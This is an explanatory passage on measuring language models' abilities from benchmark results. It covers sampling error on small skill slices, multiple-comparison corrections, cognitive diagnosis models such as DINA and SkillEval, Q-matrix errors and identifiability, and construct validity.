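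Real slices vary widely in size. The table groups the skill names that Moayeri and colleagues got from written solutions into finer bands by number of items, and gives the standard error for a model with 70% accuracy.

| Items with a very similar skill | Skill names | Share of names | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 2,399 | 50% | 15 or more |
| 10 to 24 | 560 | 12% | 9 to 15 |
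| 25 to 49 | 451 | 9% | 7 to 9 |
| 50 to 99 | 409 | 9% | 5 to 6 |
| 100 to 249 | 491 | 10% | 3 to 5 |
| 250 to 999 | 290 | 6% | 1 to 3 |
| 1,000 or more | 164 | 3% | 1 or less |

Their minimum of 100 items excludes 80% of these names. A minimum of 25 would keep nearly twice as many names, but the smallest slices would have twice the error. The better minimum depends on how the scores will be used. A developer looking for possible weaknesses to investigate might accept an error of 9 points, but someone choosing between two similar models could not.

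Zhang and colleagues compared 41 models' estimated scores for each mathematical ability with their accuracy on the items labelled with that ability. The weak correlations were for abilities with fewer than ten items. Chance error is a likely reason, but perhaps not the only one. Six of the 13 thinking skills on their list had at most three items in every benchmark, but no area of mathematical knowledge did. Some of these skills may have few items because they are vaguely defined and so hard to recognise in an item, and adding items would not fix that.

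Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues use a cut-off of more than ten items. This is a low bar, because a score based on 11 items still has an interval of about ±27 points.

### How wide a gap can chance produce?

Comparing two models on many slices of a benchmark will produce some wide gaps, even if the models are identical. At the usual 95% level, about 15 of 300 comparisons would look significant by chance. The widest gaps get the most attention, but they are also the most likely to have been enlarged by chance.

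Moayeri and colleagues compared each of three models with the average of the other two on about 300 slices, which makes 900 gaps. To estimate what chance alone would produce, suppose that:

- all three models have a true accuracy of 70% on every slice (their actual average over the twelve benchmarks was about 68%);
- every slice has exactly 100 items, and no two slices share any;
- the models' marks on an item are unrelated, so pairing doesn't help.

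Averaging two models halves the variance of their score, so the standard error of a gap is √(1.5 × 0.21/100), or 5.6 points. If q is the chance that one gap exceeds a given size, the chance that none of the 900 does is about (1 − q)⁹⁰⁰. This equals one half when q is 0.00077, which corresponds to a gap of 3.4 standard errors, or 19 points. The widest gap would therefore exceed that about half the time, even though the models were equally good at everything.

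The reported gaps are no wider than that: 18 points for molar mass, 19 for constitutional law, 16.7 for GPT-4o's lead on identifying traffic signals, and about 20 for the widest. But the assumptions are pessimistic, because all the models answered the same items and 100 is only the minimum slice size. The text doesn't give the exact sizes of the molar-mass and constitutional-law slices, so the table shows how the estimate changes with size.

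| Items per slice | Widest chance gap, marks unrelated | Widest chance gap, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 points | 13 points |
| 200 | 13 points | 9 points |
| 400 | 9 points | 7 points |

Slices also share items, which reduces the number of separate comparisons and makes an extreme gap less likely. Clusters of related questions make such a gap more likely. On balance, gaps of 18 to 20 points are probably too wide to be due to chance alone, but the true differences are probably smaller than the reported ones.

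### Evidence that some gaps are real

Nearly all of Gemini's greatest weaknesses were in law, and its strengths were in mathematics and science. This suggests that the widest gaps were not just due to chance, since chance gaps would be scattered over unrelated abilities. The evidence would be stronger if the slices shared no questions. One legal question can carry several legal labels, so the same wrong answers can count in several slices.

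Some differences between releases are too large to be sampling error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly 50 percentage points more accurate than Claude 3 Opus on many law slices of at least 100 items, which is about seven standard errors even without pairing. The answers to legal questions had clearly changed, although the change could have been partly in their format.

Moayeri and colleagues also split each slice into items from MMLU-Pro, which is text only, and items from benchmarks with images. For each of the three models, accuracy on the two parts had a correlation of at least 0.79 across skills. The parts share no items, so the correlation can't come from counting the same answers twice. But it could arise because some skills are harder than others for every model. A better test of the gaps between models would be whether Gemini's lead or deficit on a skill appears in both parts.

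The 3% gain from routing is more direct evidence, because it depends on differences between models and the routing chose a model for each item without using that item's result. Together, these results support a broad contrast between law and science more strongly than they support a precise gap on any one skill.

### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to publish the number of items and the standard error next to each score. For comparisons between models, Miller also recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores on each item. Readers can't work these out from two accuracies, so researchers need to keep each model's score on every item.

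Researchers who make many comparisons can demand stronger evidence for each. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted 5% risk of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. The correction matters even for whole benchmarks. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 possible pairs.

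Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the number of items needed much more for ability scores. With 300 comparisons between two models, a gap has to exceed about 3.8 standard errors instead of 2, and detecting a true gap of 10 points in 80% of cases takes about 450 items per slice instead of 165. For the 900 gaps above, with slices of 100 items, the correction would require a gap of about 16 points if the models' item scores have a correlation of 0.5, and about 23 points if they are uncorrelated. The reported gaps on molar mass and constitutional law would exceed the first threshold but not the second.

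An alternative is to find the widest gaps with half of the items and measure them with the other half. Selecting the widest gaps then does not bias their measured size, but scores on each half have a standard error 1.4 times that of scores on the full slice.

Noisy scores can also be pulled towards the accuracy that a model's total would predict for the slice. If T is the variance of true ability scores around that prediction and E is the squared standard error, the adjusted score is

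predicted accuracy + T/(T + E) × (slice accuracy − predicted accuracy).

Suppose a model's total score predicts that it will get 70% on a slice, but it gets 40%, and true ability scores typically differ from the prediction by 10 points. The adjusted score is about 60% if the slice has 10 items, 45% if it has 100 and 41% if it has 1,000. The adjustment prevents a few unlucky answers from looking like a serious weakness, but it also makes a real weakness look mild when the slice has few items. Because it moves every score toward the prediction, it also makes the abilities look more alike than the raw scores do.

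Asking each question several times reduces the error without any new items or labels. Wang separates the noise from a model's varying answers, which averaging reduces, from the noise due to the choice of questions, which it doesn't. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates the smallest difference that would count as significant between two typical models:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
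|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing and averaging work best together because pairing removes much of the noise from the choice of questions and averaging removes much of the remaining noise. Generating the extra answers takes more computing time.

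Miller advises against lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, to reduce noise. Doing so can turn variation between answers into variation between questions, which averaging can't remove. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a code-reasoning benchmark, fit this warning. The total noise was about the same at a low temperature as at a high one, but more of it came from the questions at the low temperature.

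The remaining option is to write new items for slices that have few. Moayeri and colleagues had GPT-4o turn individual steps of its solutions into short questions about a single skill, such as which notes appear on a sheet of music. They produced 20 questions for each of 60 skills and asked every model each question five times. They counted how often a model contradicted itself instead of marking its answers, since at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong. Models contradicted themselves more often on skills with low slice accuracy (correlation −0.675).

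Checking whether a model contradicts itself doesn't require reference answers, but a model that gives the same wrong answer five times will pass. With only twenty new questions per skill, the standard error is about 10 points for a model that contradicts itself on 30% of them. That is precise enough to reveal a severe weakness, but not to rank models with similar scores.

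## What do cognitive diagnosis models add to simple averages?

In the invented chemistry benchmark, model Y got item 7, the molar mass of a drawn molecule, wrong. The error counted against both structure and calculation, although Y's other answers suggest that it misread the drawing. Slice accuracy can't take those other answers into account because it uses one column of the Q-matrix at a time. A *cognitive diagnosis model* is a statistical model that estimates the whole ability profile at once, from all the answers and the full Q-matrix.

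Kikumi Tatsuoka introduced the Q-matrix in 1983 as part of the rule space method, which is meant to identify the rules students follow when they answer test questions. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) traces a family of diagnosis models back to this work. It argues that the main obstacle to using them widely has been that experts must build each Q-matrix by hand.

### Slips and guesses

One of the simplest diagnosis models is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". It treats each ability as either present or absent, so αᵢₖ is 1 if test taker i has mastered ability k and 0 otherwise. The product

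ηᵢⱼ = Πₖ αᵢₖ^(qⱼₖ)

is 1 if the test taker has mastered every ability that item j needs, and 0 if even one is missing. (Abilities that the item doesn't need have qⱼₖ = 0 and drop out of the product.) The chance of a right answer is

P(Sᵢⱼ = 1) = (1 − sⱼ)^(ηᵢⱼ) × gⱼ^(1 − ηᵢⱼ).

Here sⱼ is the *slip* rate, the chance of failing the item despite having every ability it needs, and gⱼ is the *guess* rate, the chance of getting it right while lacking at least one of them. De la Torre's *DINA Model and Parameter Estimation* (2009) analyses the item 7⅗ − ⅘, which needs three skills: subtracting simple fractions, separating the whole number from the fraction, and borrowing. In data from 2,144 middle-school students, those with all three skills got it right 87% of the time, so the slip rate was 13%.

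Model Y's failure on item 7 shows how the method works. Suppose every item has a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, and Y starts with a 50% chance of having mastered each ability. A right answer on a single-ability item multiplies the odds of mastery by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and a wrong answer by 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. Y had one right and one wrong answer on structure, so its chance of having mastered structure is 36%. It had two right answers on calculation, so its chance of having mastered calculation is 95%. Item 7 then changes these probabilities as follows.

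| What Y has mastered | Before item 7 | Chance of a wrong answer | After the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both abilities | 34% | 0.1 | 6% |
| Structure only | 2% | 0.8 | 2% |
| Calculation only | 61% | 0.8 | 87% |
| Neither | 3% | 0.8 | 4% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, divided by the sum of all four products. The wrong answer mostly lowers the diagnosis model's estimate for structure, the ability that was already in doubt. The chance that Y has mastered structure falls from 36% to 9%, while the chance for calculation falls only from 95% to 93%. The same answer lowers Y's accuracy on the calculation slice from 2 of 2 to 2 of 3.

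In practice, researchers estimate the slip and guess rates from many test takers' answers to the same items. De la Torre points out that someone who solves an item by a method that the Q-matrix doesn't list will also appear to be guessing. For example, a language model may have memorised the molar mass of salt.

### Items that need every ability and items that need only one

DINA assumes that answering an item correctly requires all of its labelled abilities. A related model, DINO, assumes that any one of them is enough. DINO suits items that can be solved in several ways, but Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Models for Cognitive Diagnosis*, warn that it can overestimate ability.

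Real items often fit neither assumption exactly. DINA nearly fits the book-trading puzzle that Arda and colleagues describe, where language models with both skills did far better than the rest. But it would assign a single guess rate to the other three groups, whose success rates differed. On Arda and colleagues' writing task, DINO would assign the same success rate to language models with either skill or both, even though those with only the Urdu skill did less than half as well as the others.

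A more general model, G-DINA, gives every combination of an item's abilities its own success rate. An item with two labels has four such rates and an item with five has 32, so the model needs more data. *Cognitive diagnostic modelling in healthcare professions education* defends the stricter DINA for tests whose designers want to be sure that a candidate has every competency.

### DINA applied to language models

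With K skills there are 2ᴷ possible profiles. Five skills give 32 profiles, but 28 give about 268 million, far too many to consider one by one. De la Torre describes a shortcut that assumes a single general proficiency, which raises the chance of mastering each skill. For five skills, this replaces the 31 unknown proportions of students with each profile with 6 numbers. The shortcut hardly changed most of the slip and guess estimates for the fraction items, so general proficiency seems to have described fairly well which skills students had together.

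In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) fitted DINA to the answers of 2,765 language models on 903 difficult mathematics problems. To avoid labelling by hand, they grouped the problems by the similarity of their text and solutions, which gave 28 abilities and one starting label per problem. Their algorithm then estimated each model's mastery profile and revised the labels wherever the answers gave strong enough evidence against them.

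Some revisions make sense. A problem about the shortest distance from a point to a curve was first labeled only "range of functions" and gained "solve equations", which its solution requires. Another lost a label for complex numbers, which appear in its solution but don't affect the final calculation. But the abilities were named for the original groups, so when items are added to or removed from a group based on the answers, its name may no longer describe what its items have in common.

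The average guess rate was 0.15. Language models with "mastery" of every required ability still failed about half of the time, compared with 13% for the students on the fraction item. The exact rate is unclear because Liu and colleagues report 0.53 for slipping (failing despite mastery), but their formula uses the same symbol for the chance of success after mastery. The researchers attribute the high failure rate to the difficulty of the problems, but missing labels could have the same effect.

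Their simulations suggest that individual entries in a profile are more dependable than the profile as a whole. The simulated answers followed DINA exactly, with 3,000 test takers, 1,000 items, 30 abilities, and slip and guess rates of 0.3. The method got 98% of the individual mastery entries right but only 61% of the complete profiles, because one error in 30 entries makes a profile wrong. With 2,000 items, it got 94% of the profiles right.

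### One continuous ability, then several

DINA cannot distinguish a test taker who has barely mastered calculation from an expert. Item response theory, which became established through the work of Frederic Lord and Georg Rasch from the 1950s onward, puts ability on a continuous scale. Its usual form with one ability is

P(Sᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))),

where θᵢ is the test taker's ability, bⱼ is the item's difficulty, and aⱼ is its *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the item separates strong test takers from weak ones. With aⱼ = 1, someone whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance of success, and someone one unit below has a 27% chance. The curve has the same shape as the one that Zhou and colleagues use, but they take difficulty from ratings of the item's text, while item response theory estimates it from the answers.

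Adding easy items raises a plain average, but it doesn't systematically raise the estimates of θ, because the formula already predicts that most models will get those items right. Each model still gets only one number, though.

With two abilities, the formula becomes

P(Sᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aⱼ₁θᵢ₁ + aⱼ₂θᵢ₂ + bⱼ))),

where bⱼ now measures how easy the item is. Because the formula adds the abilities together, a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other. For item 7 this is doubtful, since no amount of skill at arithmetic helps a model that has misread the molecule.

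### Why unlabelled dimensions have no fixed meaning

If researchers fit this formula without a Q-matrix, nothing in the answers determines what each dimension means. Suppose that a language model has an ability of 2 on a structure dimension and −1 on a calculation dimension. One item depends only on structure and another only on calculation. Rotating both axes by 45 degrees changes every number except the predictions:

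| | Original axes | Rotated axes |
|---|---|---|
| The language model's abilities | 2 and −1 | 0.71 and −2.12 |
| Weights of the structure item | 1 and 0 | 0.71 and −0.71 |
| Weights of the calculation item | 0 and 1 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Weighted sum for the structure item | 2 | 2 |
| Weighted sum for the calculation item | −1 | −1 |

On the original axes, the model is good at structure and bad at calculation. On the rotated ones, it is slightly above average in overall strength and leans heavily away from calculation. Both descriptions predict an 88% chance of success on the structure item and 27% on the calculation item (with bⱼ = 0). They also agree on every other item, as would a description at any other angle, because (Ra)·(Rθ) = a·θ for any rotation R. Two training runs can therefore fit equally well and give very different profiles.

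A Q-matrix prevents this by requiring some weights to be zero. The structure item has no label for calculation, so its weight on calculation must be 0. The rotated solution gives it a weight of −0.71, which breaks the rule.

### How SkillEval builds a profile

SkillEval, which Arda and colleagues published in October 2026, combines labels from a language model with a neural version of this approach. It uses about 36 million marked answers from 3,811 language models on 9,523 items. The items come from five benchmarks, which cover competition mathematics (MATH), assorted reasoning tasks (BBH), graduate-level science (GPQA), long reasoning puzzles (MuSR) and instruction following (IFEval).

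Arda and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini name the skills that each item needs, which produced 13,276 different names. A program converted each name into an embedding and repeatedly merged the most similar groups of names until 100 groups remained. An item gets a 1 in the Q-matrix for every group that contains one of its names. Items had an average of 2.9 names before merging and 1.5 groups after. The groups average 139 items each, but 36% have fewer than ten.

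They chose this merging method because it best predicted the language models' answers. Two other methods produced groups that were more distinct in meaning but predicted slightly worse. The 100 skills therefore depend partly on which grouping predicts answers best.

The statistical part is a neural cognitive diagnosis model:

P(Sᵢⱼ = 1) = σ( f( aⱼ(θᵢ − dⱼ) ⊙ qⱼ ) ).

- θᵢ holds language model i's 100 skill levels, each between 0 and 1.
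- dⱼ holds the item's difficulty on each skill, also between 0 and 1.
- aⱼ is the item's discrimination.
- qⱼ is the item's row of the Q-matrix, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so skills without a label become 0.
- f is a small neural network that combines the result into one number, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns that number into a probability.

Suppose item 7 has a discrimination of 0.5 and difficulties of 0.5 for structure and 0.6 for calculation. For a language model with respective levels of 0.8 and 0.4 in these skills, the network's inputs are 0.15 and −0.10, with zero for every other skill. The network learns from the data how to combine these inputs, so the researchers don't have to choose between "and" and "or" beforehand.

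All the weights in the network are zero or positive, so raising any skill level never lowers the predicted chance of success. This property is called *monotonicity*. Without it, a high calculation score could predict failure on calculation items. But monotonicity doesn't guarantee that a score measures the skill it is named after, because the score could reflect anything that helps on the labelled items, including the language model's overall strength.

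The prediction depends on how a skill level compares with each item's difficulty, so a level of 0.6 means little by itself and is not a success rate. Arda and colleagues estimate difficulty and discrimination from an embedding of the item's text, so SkillEval can make predictions for items that no language model has answered yet. Zhang and colleagues use nearly the same equation for their ability scores.

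### Stable profiles and weaker predictions

Arda and colleagues trained SkillEval five times from different random starting points. For each skill, they correlated the language models' levels in one run with their levels in another, and the average correlation was 0.96. They did the same with IRTNet, a neural form of item response theory with several hundred unlabelled dimensions, and the correlation was about zero. Free rotation of the dimensions would produce this result, so they also rotated each pair of IRTNet runs to match as closely as possible. The correlation rose to 0.43 with 232 dimensions, 0.17 with 512 and 0.10 with 1,024.

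IRTNet's runs still differed after the best rotation, so rotation can't be the only source of instability. The correlation was lower in the larger versions, so IRTNet may have had more dimensions than the answers could determine. The comparison with SkillEval doesn't separate the effect of these extra dimensions from the effect of the labels, because SkillEval has only 100 dimensions and IRTNet has at least 34 times as many trainable parameters.

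The labels also limit what SkillEval can learn about an item. The table shows how often each method gave a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Items seen in training | New items |
|---|---|---|
| Item response theory with one ability | 86.2% | not possible |
| IRTNet, largest version | 81.7% | 75.4% |
| SkillEval | 81.7% | 72.2% |

On new items, SkillEval scored 3.2 points lower than IRTNet, which can use all of its dimensions for every item. On familiar items, the oldest and simplest method, which gives each language model only one ability, beat both. That method has an advantage because it estimates every item's difficulty and discrimination directly from the answers, while SkillEval infers them from the text. The result shows that dividing ability into 100 skills doesn't make up for measuring item difficulty poorly, but it doesn't prove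 that one ability is enough.

SkillEval did better at comparing language models within a benchmark. Its predicted scores on new items correlated with the actual scores at 0.977 for mathematics and 0.966 for following instructions, compared with 0.852 and 0.718 for IRTNet. Arda and colleagues consider such comparisons more important for evaluation than predicting single answers.

They also compared SkillEval with simple counting on 200 language models that were not in SkillEval's training data. Each method estimated a model's score on each of the five benchmarks from a small number of its answers. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

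| Answers used | Counting right answers | SkillEval, random items | SkillEval, chosen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21.7 | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
| 500 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.6 |

In the last column, SkillEval chose each item based on the answers so far, favouring items with uncertain outcomes and several labels. It was far more accurate than counting with 20 answers, but only slightly more accurate with 500. Much of the early advantage comes from its starting point, the typical profile of the 3,048 language models used for training. Before any answers, that profile gave an error of 9.5 points, lower than the error from counting 100 answers. Counting would probably do better if it also started from the typical score and adjusted it as answers came in.

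Estimating ability profiles took more answers than estimating benchmark scores. Skill levels estimated from 100 chosen answers had an average correlation of 0.53 with those estimated from all 7,618 available answers. With 500 chosen answers, the average correlation was 0.655. A diagnosis model can therefore estimate a benchmark score well while the ability profile is still quite uncertain.

### Why stable numbers can be wrong

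The correlation of 0.96 shows that SkillEval gives nearly the same profile when it starts from different random numbers. The answers and the Q-matrix were the same in every run, so errors in the labels were the same too. If someone swapped the column names "structure" and "calculation" in the Q-matrix, every estimate would be just as stable and every prediction just as accurate, but both names would be wrong. The same limit applies when researchers estimate the labels from answers. By the theorem that Liu and colleagues cite in support of their method, researchers can recover the columns of the Q-matrix from the answers only up to their order, so they can't tell from the answers which skill name belongs to which column.

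A harder test is to estimate the same abilities from different items. When Zhang and colleagues compared ability estimates across three mathematics benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.66, well below 0.96, though the two figures come from different abilities and language models. Even 0.66 could partly reflect overall strength, because language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

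No one knows a test taker's true profile, so researchers often judge a diagnosis model by how well it predicts answers. Cheng and Liu (2019), in *Enhancing Item Response Theory for Cognitive Diagnosis*, give this reason for testing their method on predictions. But SkillEval predicted answers almost equally well with very different lists of skills. When Arda and colleagues repeated the analysis with between 50 and 500 groups, accuracy on new items stayed between 71.6% and 72.1%, on the scale where guessing gives 50%. SkillEval's accuracy as a router improved from 64.0% to 67.6%, so the finer lists did add some information. Arda and colleagues chose 100 groups as a compromise between performance and readability.

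One likely reason is that predictions of single answers depend mostly on the items. SkillEval scored 68% on the same scale when it gave each of the 200 new language models the typical profile, and only 69% after using all of their answers. If a language model's own profile adds one percentage point, a somewhat better or worse list of skills will hardly change the score. Good predictions on this measure are therefore weak evidence for a particular Q-matrix.

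Results from educational tests are often more sensitive to errors in the Q-matrix. *Applying the M2 Statistic to Evaluate the Fit of Diagnostic Classification Models* cites earlier findings that these errors can be a major cause of poor model fit. Educational tests are much shorter than language model benchmarks (the simulations in that paper use 20 items), and models such as DINA make stricter assumptions than a neural network that learns how skills combine.

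### What a wrong Q-matrix does

Rupp and Templin (2008), in *The effects of Q-Matrix misspecification on parameter estimates and classification accuracy*, studied these errors in DINA. They took a test with an item for every possible combination of four abilities and changed one entry of the Q-matrix for each item. Removing a label that an item needed raised its estimated slip rate, and adding one that it didn't need raised its estimated guess rate.

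To see why, suppose that two unrelated abilities are each present in half of the test takers, and that the true slip rate is 0.1 and the true guess rate is 0.2.

- *A missing label.* Item 7 needs structure and calculation, but its label says only calculation. Half of those who can calculate also have structure and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 20% of the time. Together they succeed 55% of the time, so the slip rate appears to be 0.45.
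- *An extra label.* An item needs only calculation, but its labels say structure and calculation. Those who lack at least one of the two include people who can calculate but lack structure, and they succeed 90% of the time. The whole group succeeds 43% of the time, so the guess rate appears to be 0.43.

High slip or guess rates can be a sign that some labels are wrong. In Liu and colleagues' study of language models, the slip rates were high enough to justify checking the labels, especially since most of them came from a grouping that allowed only one label per item.

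The errors also affect the profiles. Rupp and Templin found high rates of misclassification among test takers whose combination of abilities no longer appeared in the Q-matrix. Other test takers were affected much less, so a diagnosis model could be accurate on average and still be wrong about most language models with a particular combination of abilities.

### When the answers cannot settle the profile

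Even a correct Q-matrix may not contain enough information. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, worked out exactly when answers can determine DINA's slip rates, guess rates and the share of test takers with each profile. The Q-matrix has to meet three conditions:

1. Every ability has at least one item that needs only that ability.
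2. At least three items need each ability.
3. After setting aside one single-ability item for each ability, no two columns of the remaining table are the same.

The invented chemistry benchmark meets all three conditions. Each ability has two items that test it alone and appears in at least three items altogether. The three columns still differ from one another when items 1, 3 and 5 are set aside. With enough test takers, the eight items could determine the slip and guess rates, but three or four items per ability would still leave much doubt about which abilities any one language model has.

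Gu and Xu also give an example that fails. A test has ten items, of which one needs only the first ability, one needs only the second, and the other eight need both. They simulated 100,000 test takers and found two sets of estimates that fit the answers equally well:

| Guess rate | True value | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item for the first ability | 0.20 | 0.199 | 0.321 |
| Item for the second ability | 0.20 | 0.201 | 0.046 |

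The choice between the two sets matters for the diagnosis. In the first set, someone with the ability is about 4 times as likely to answer the second item correctly as someone without it, and in the second set about 18 times as likely. More test takers would not help, because infinitely many other sets fit equally well. Adding items that separate the two abilities would solve the problem.

*Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for the Identifiability of the Q-matrix* (2018) shows that, if the Q-matrix is also unknown, the same three conditions are necessary and sufficient for the answers to determine it along with DINA's other quantities. Meeting them takes at least K + ⌈log₂K⌉ + 1 items for K abilities. For 100 abilities, that is 108 items, which any large benchmark has. Having enough items that need only one ability is harder, because almost all real questions need several. These results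 apply to DINA and closely related models, not directly to SkillEval's neural network.

The conditions, like the theorem that Liu and colleagues cite, also assume that every combination of abilities occurs among the test takers. But 2,765 language models can't include all 268 million combinations of 28 abilities. Liu and colleagues' simulations also broke this assumption, yet the method still recovered nearly all the labels, so it may not need every combination.

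The assumption matters more when two abilities almost always occur together. If every language model that can calculate can also read structures, and vice versa, no set of their answers can show whether the labels describe two abilities or one. *Applying GenAI to Optimize Q-Matrix Construction for Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment* notes that test designers often merge abilities with very high correlations, on the grounds that they probably measure the same thing. But it warns that errors in the Q-matrix can produce such correlations, so designers need to check the labels before merging.

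## Do scores on differently named abilities vary independently across models?

Scores on differently named abilities tend to rise and fall together across models. If two abilities always occur together, the models' answers alone can't separate them. In three studies of large model collections, scores on different tasks had average correlations between 0.56 and 0.73. A single dimension often accounts for most of what the scores have in common. Researchers disagree about what that dimension is, and how large it appears depends on which models they include and how they process the scores.

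### What would justify calling a label an ability?

Psychologists faced the same problem with traits such as anxiety, which no single test defines. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that such a trait gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a set of predicted relations between the trait, other traits and observable behaviour. For calculation in chemistry, we might predict that models' calculation scores correlate strongly with their scores on a second calculation test, correlate only weakly with their structure scores, and rise when the models get a calculator. If the predictions fail, the test or the theory is flawed.

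In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a table for checking two of these predictions. *Convergent validity* means that scores meant to measure the same ability correlate strongly, even when the tests have different formats. *Discriminant validity* means that scores meant to measure different abilities correlate weakly, even when the tests share a format. To fill in the table, researchers test at least two abilities in at least two formats and correlate all the scores.

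Suppose a chemistry benchmark tests structure and calculation, each with multiple-choice and written answers. The last three columns give invented correlations across models for three possible outcomes.

| Pair of scores | In common | Passes | Fails: format | Fails: overall strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, multiple-choice and written | Ability | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Calculation, multiple-choice and written | Ability | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
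| Structure and calculation, both multiple-choice | Format | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Structure and calculation, both written | Format | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Structure multiple-choice, calculation written | Neither | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Structure written, calculation multiple-choice | Neither | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

In the "Passes" column, two scores agree best when they measure the same ability. In the "format" column, they agree best when the answers have the same format, so "multiple-choice" and "written" would be better names than "structure" and "calculation". In the last column, the two calculation scores agree very well with each other, but they agree just as well with the structure scores. High agreement between two tests of the same ability is therefore not enough to justify the ability's name.

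ChemInsight's printed examples suggest that it tests each of its six dimensions mostly in one answer format. If it does, the dimensions could not go into such a table.

A low correlation can also mislead, because chance errors weaken correlations. If two scores have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂).

Two slices that measure the same ability, each with a reliability of 0.5, would have a correlation of only 0.5. Someone who ignored the reliabilities might conclude that the slices measure two loosely related abilities. The low reliability of small slices can therefore make abilities look more distinct than they are, while wrong labels and shared items usually have the opposite effect.

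### What does a skill name claim?

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that anyone who credits a model with a capability such as reasoning needs a network of this kind, and should draw it up before writing the benchmark. The paper compares this view with two later ones from psychology:

- Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, because research on their inner workings has mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, and not for anything as broad as reasoning.
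- Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence supports the way people interpret and use a score. Freiesleben objects that this gives designers little help in working out what the ability is.

Freiesleben's example takes its network from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme. A model's reasoning score is a weighted average of its scores on narrower tasks, such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms. The network predicts that this score is positively related to working memory and unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the results don't match the prediction, the designers must change either the benchmarks or the network. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first because methods for designing them are still immature.

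The proposal's strength is that a name can fail the test. But if designers can revise both the benchmarks and the network after seeing the results, they can justify almost any name, so they need to commit to their predictions in advance. The prediction about emotional intelligence would also probably fail in a mixed collection of models, where nearly all tasks are positively correlated, so its failure would provide little evidence about the reasoning benchmark in particular.

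A more modest position is to use "skill" only as a description. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) apply the word to statistical dimensions in benchmark results, and say that their analogy with psychological testing is mathematical rather than cognitive. Used this way, the word needs less evidence because it only summarises which tasks' scores vary together. But it is hard to keep to this use. They still conclude that their dimensions are "distinct, stable capabilities", which is a claim about the models.

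Kearns doubts that categories of human ability suit language models. A model's performance depends on its parameter count, and its training text may contain the test questions. Neither is true of people, so importing a whole scheme such as Cattell-Horn-Carroll could distort the results. There is some evidence for this doubt. According to Kearns, Ilić and Gignac tried in 2024 to group leaderboard tasks under that scheme's abilities and could not get an acceptable fit.

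Freiesleben accepts that a network for language models may eventually differ from the human one, but would still start with the human one because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever the designers intend. This is a good reason to test whether the human meaning applies to models, but it isn't evidence that it does.

Few benchmark designers test validity this thoroughly. Bean and colleagues had 29 reviewers examine benchmark papers from major conferences from 2018 to 2024. The reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. About half of the papers offered evidence of validity, which could be as simple as using real-world tasks.

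Only 35.2% of the papers compared their results with another benchmark of something similar, which can show convergent validity. Showing discriminant validity also requires a comparison with a benchmark of something different. Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests were used to compare results in 16.0% of the papers. Another potential problem is that 21.1% required answers in a particular structure, which can be difficult in itself, so the scores may partly reflect formatting skill. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately (average chance-corrected agreement of 0.52).

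### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis, the method behind the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme, treats a model's score on task j as

xⱼ = λⱼ₁f₁ + λⱼ₂f₂ + … + eⱼ.

Each f is the model's position on one hidden dimension, or factor. The *loading* λ measures how strongly the task depends on that factor, and eⱼ is the part of the score unrelated to the other tasks, including chance error. If the scores are standardised and the factors are uncorrelated, the predicted correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over all factors. Two tasks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 on a single factor should have a correlation of 0.72.

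A program finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations. Researchers decide how many factors to keep, often by counting those larger than random data would produce, and then name each factor after the tasks with the highest loadings.

They also choose how to rotate the factors. Rotation leaves the predictions unchanged, as it does with the unlabelled dimensions in item response theory, but it can make a general factor appear or disappear. The next table describes the same four invented tasks in two ways.

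| | General factor | Contrast factor | Rotated factor 1 | Rotated factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two structure tasks | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Two calculation tasks | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Share of common variance | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

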